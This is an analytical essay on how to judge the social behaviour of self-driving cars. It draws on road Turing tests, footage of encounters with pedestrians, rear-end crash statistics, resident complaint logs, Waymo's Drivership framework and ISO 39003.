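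*Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) describes a version of the Turing test on real roads. After each stage of a ride, sixty-nine passengers judged whether a human or an AI had been driving. They recognised the AI more often than chance, but when a human had driven, their answers were about as accurate as guesses.

Passing such a test would be weak evidence of ethical behaviour, because human drivers also pass cyclists too closely. Failing it may not matter either, if people recognise the car as self-driving because it brakes early. Passengers also feel the car accelerate, whereas pedestrians only see it from outside.

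A better test of predictability would be to stop a video one second before a car gives way or drives on, and ask viewers which it will do. If they were right about human drivers in 85% of clips and about the automated car in 65%, the maker could not call its car predictable. Viewers would have to see the clips from a pedestrian's or cyclist's position, since a camera above the road shows things that neither can see.

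### Videos of real encounters

Real traffic includes interactions that researchers did not think to test in experiments. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a study in which Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed in self-driving cars.

In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. As a self-driving car slows, the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat opens the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

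An automatic check might find little wrong with this, because the car slowed for people near the road, waited, and moved off after a long pause without touching anyone. The failure was in the sequence: the adults at first declined to cross, then started to cross when the car stopped, and the car moved off as they stepped out. To catch this, a tester would have to treat a long stop beside waiting pedestrians as an offer to let them cross, and fail any car that moves off while they are accepting it.

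The videos cannot show how often such misunderstandings happen. Enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, the researchers studied selected sequences in depth, and the cars ran software from 2023 or earlier. Human drivers misread pedestrians too, so comparing them with self-driving cars would require footage of both on the same streets.

Brown's team calls its study *The Halting Problem*, after self-driving cars' habit of stopping in the road when they detect a problem. According to The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, they have done so even near emergency vehicles. Other road users then have to find a way round, though stopping may look cautious from inside the car. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that studies of robots in public repeatedly find bystanders clearing space for the machines and adapting to their movements. A car's record of smooth, collision-free trips may therefore depend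 on effort by other people that its maker never measured. A researcher could measure this effort by filming a junction and comparing how often pedestrians change course for automated cars and for human drivers.

### What rear-end collisions can show

If drivers misjudge when an automated car will stop, they should rear-end it more often than a human-driven car. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, tested this with the automated-car crash reports that companies filed in California between October 2014 and March 2020. The data for human drivers came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 people in their own cars. Other vehicles rear-ended the automated cars 17.2 times per million miles and the human-driven cars 3.6 times, a ratio of 4.8. Reed and colleagues cite this ratio as confirmation that predictability matters.

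Much of the difference may come from where the cars drove. Human drivers had a rate of 7.6 in business and industrial areas, which reduces the ratio to about 2.3. Waymo, which then tested mainly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, not significantly different from that of human drivers in such areas. Cruise, which tested in the centre of San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, and Goodall could not rule out the dense traffic there as the explanation.

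Automated cars were hit while stationary 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business areas. For moving cars, the difference from human drivers in similar areas was not significant. Goodall infers that if the cars' behaviour contributed, the likely cause was where and when they stopped, not how sharply they braked. But a car in dense traffic spends more time stationary per mile, which gives other drivers more chances to hit it. The reports also don't show whether a driver misread a stop or was looking at a phone.

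More recently, however, Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars were rear-ended less often than human-driven cars. They counted 13 reportable two-vehicle crashes of this kind between 2021 and 2024, which is 40% below the human rate, though with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% below to 3% above. This result is compatible with Goodall's, because Goodall counted every contact, however light. Teoh and colleagues judged about 80% of the front-to-rear incidents in the federal reports, which cover all companies, too minor for a police report. Drivers may still run into Waymo's cars more often than into other cars, if the additional collisions are minor.

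The share of rear-end crashes in which the automated car is the one hit is a poor measure of how much its behaviour confuses other drivers. Waymo's cars were the ones hit in 13 of 15 such crashes, but that share is high mainly because they so rarely run into anyone. A company could get a better indicator from its own sensor data by counting how often the driver behind had to brake hard when the car stopped for no visible reason.

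### Residents, emergency crews and complaint logs

People who live where self-driving cars operate meet them repeatedly, including in the dark and in the rain. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) uses a survey of more than 1,200 people in Pittsburgh to study how pedestrians' and cyclists' backgrounds and past encounters with the vehicles relate to their trust in them and their sense of safety.

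A single survey can show that experience and opinion are linked, but not whether one caused the other. If people who often meet self-driving cars trust them more, the encounters may have reassured them, or nervous cyclists may have changed their routes to avoid them. To find out, researchers could question the same people before the cars arrive and again a year later, in one neighbourhood that gets the cars and another that doesn't.

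Cities also collect complaints. Austin publishes a log of autonomous vehicle incidents reported by residents and city staff. Such a log can include events that crash reports leave out, such as a close pass or a blocked driveway, but the number of entries also depends on people's willingness to complain. If 1,000 people a month have a bad encounter and 2% report it, the city receives 20 complaints. If a television story raises that share to 6%, the city receives 60, even though the cars drive the same way. Similarly, a neighbourhood may have no complaints because the cars drive well or because residents don't know where to complain.

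The log is therefore more useful for finding problems than for counting them. If five people independently report a car stopping across the same cycle lane, the city can ask the company for its recordings of that place.

Emergency crews could provide a rate of delays, because they normally write a report on each call-out. A city could add a question to that report about whether a self-driving vehicle delayed the crew, and for how long. It could then track the number of delays per thousand call-outs as the fleet grows. The answers would also give regulators evidence that no survey of the general public can supply on the British draft principle about interacting safely with the emergency services.

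### Waymo's account of good driving

Waymo has proposed a vocabulary for what people expect from a driver beyond avoiding crashes. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), most of whose lead authors work at Waymo, calls it Drivership. The paper defines good driving as behaviour that matches what society expects, and separates these expectations into three kinds. The table applies the three kinds to drink-driving, an example from Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025), and to a minor collision on a motorway.

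| Expectation | Drink-driving | After the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical: what people believe others will do | Some drivers are drunk | The other driver leaves the scene |
| Normative: what people believe others ought to do | Drivers are sober | Both pull onto the hard shoulder |
| Furtherance: what drivers could do to improve traffic | Drivers are sober | Both leave at the next exit, then stop |

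Drivership rests on the normative expectations, as far as physics and technology allow a car to meet them. A car can match ordinary drivers in a test without meeting those expectations. Mcity, a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, collected more than 5,000 examples of gaps in traffic that drivers accepted or rejected at a junction in Wyoming, 2,000 of them on snowy days. A car that accepts the same gaps will probably be easy to predict, but if many of those drivers force their way in, the car will be no more considerate than they are.

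Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also distinguish safety-centric behaviour, which directly affects the chance of an injury, from socially aware behaviour, which has no clear effect on safety. A lane change that people in one region consider rude may be normal and even necessary in another. Under their definition, Drivership requires safe driving but not courteous driving. ISO 39003 is stricter, because a car breaches one of the standard's principles if other road users merely perceive it as taking their space.

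The paper gives testers a way to sort complaints, but it does not yet provide a test. Waymo's NIEON benchmark models how an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road would respond to a conflict, so it covers collision avoidance but not courtesy. Such models can also misrepresent how people drive. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite an evaluation of two models in the UN rules for automated lane keeping, which found that one generally reacted to hazards later than human drivers and the other earlier.

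Under one criterion, an expectation counts only if it is stable and most people follow it. A cyclist's wish for more room might not qualify in a city where most people drive. To test a commitment to protect every category of road user, a tester would have to collect expectations from each category separately.

### Mistaken, familiar and opportunistic observers

Observers judge a car partly by what they believe about it. Michigan Public spoke to a robotaxi passenger whose car had signalled a left turn and then not turned. The passenger admitted to doing this "all the time" but had expected a robot to be perfect. Researchers could measure the effect of such beliefs by asking two groups to rate the driving in the same clip and telling only one group that a computer was driving. Any difference between the groups' ratings would then be due to what they were told.

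Observers cannot see why a car did something, so a cyclist's thanks are good evidence of how a manoeuvre felt to the cyclist, but not of whether the software took them into account.

Familiarity changes how people judge self-driving cars. After six months, pedestrians may have learned what a car's movements mean, which would make it more predictable to them. They may also have learned to stay out of its way. Approval ratings could rise in both cases, so researchers should also record whether people still cross where they used to.

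People can also learn to take advantage of a car that always yields. *Walking with Robots* mentions early observations of children who discovered they could interfere with a robot's movement by playing with its sensors. Similarly, a pedestrian who knows that a robotaxi will always stop has little reason to wait for a gap. If six people a minute step out one at a time and each holds the car up for eight seconds, it can move for only 12 seconds in every minute. Its passengers and the drivers behind it would not rate this car very highly, though the pedestrians might.

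Waymo told The Wall Street Journal that it was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which may discourage such behaviour. But a car that edges forward to make pedestrians hesitate relies on their fear, as the queue-jumper does in ISO's example. A car could instead show its intention by keeping a steady speed when it has priority, and still stop if somebody steps into the road.

### When perception and measured risk disagree

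If measurably safe driving alarms people, the manufacturer should consider the drawbacks of changing it. If the late-braking car at the crossing braked as gently as the first car, its journey would take about 2.3 seconds longer. That is a short delay to avoid frightening a pedestrian, and a company that promises to respect other road users would find it hard to justify refusing the change.

Some changes that people would like could make a self-driving car more dangerous. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues give the example of insurers that charge more to people who often brake hard, which discourages hard braking even though it is a common way to prevent a collision. A manufacturer that trained its cars never to startle anyone could make the same mistake. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that ISO 39003 calls for "optically" correct behavior but does not explain what a vehicle should do when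 this conflicts with the safest action. Their own definition puts safety first, and the published principles that protect life support this.

People may also feel safe when they are in danger. For example, a car on a road with two lanes in each direction might stop to let a pedestrian cross where there is no marked crossing. The pedestrian sees this as courteous, but the stopped car hides them from a driver approaching in the next lane. Even if pedestrians rated the manoeuvre as highly courteous, that would not justify it.

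Measured risk can also mislead, because frightened people may stay away. Suppose 1,000 cyclists a day use a street and ten of them are injured in a year. After robotaxis arrive, only 600 ride there and seven are injured. Injuries have fallen by 30%, but the risk to each remaining cyclist has risen by about 17%, and 400 people have given up the route. The fleet's crash record would show an improvement, so finding the harm would take a count of cyclists and a few interviews.

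A maker's obligations to people who find its cars threatening also depend on what it has promised. A company that has promised only to cause less harm than human drivers can answer complaints with injury rates, provided that it has checked whether people are avoiding its cars. If a company has adopted ISO's principle on taking other people's space, injury rates are not enough, and it would have to ask cyclists whether its cars take their space.
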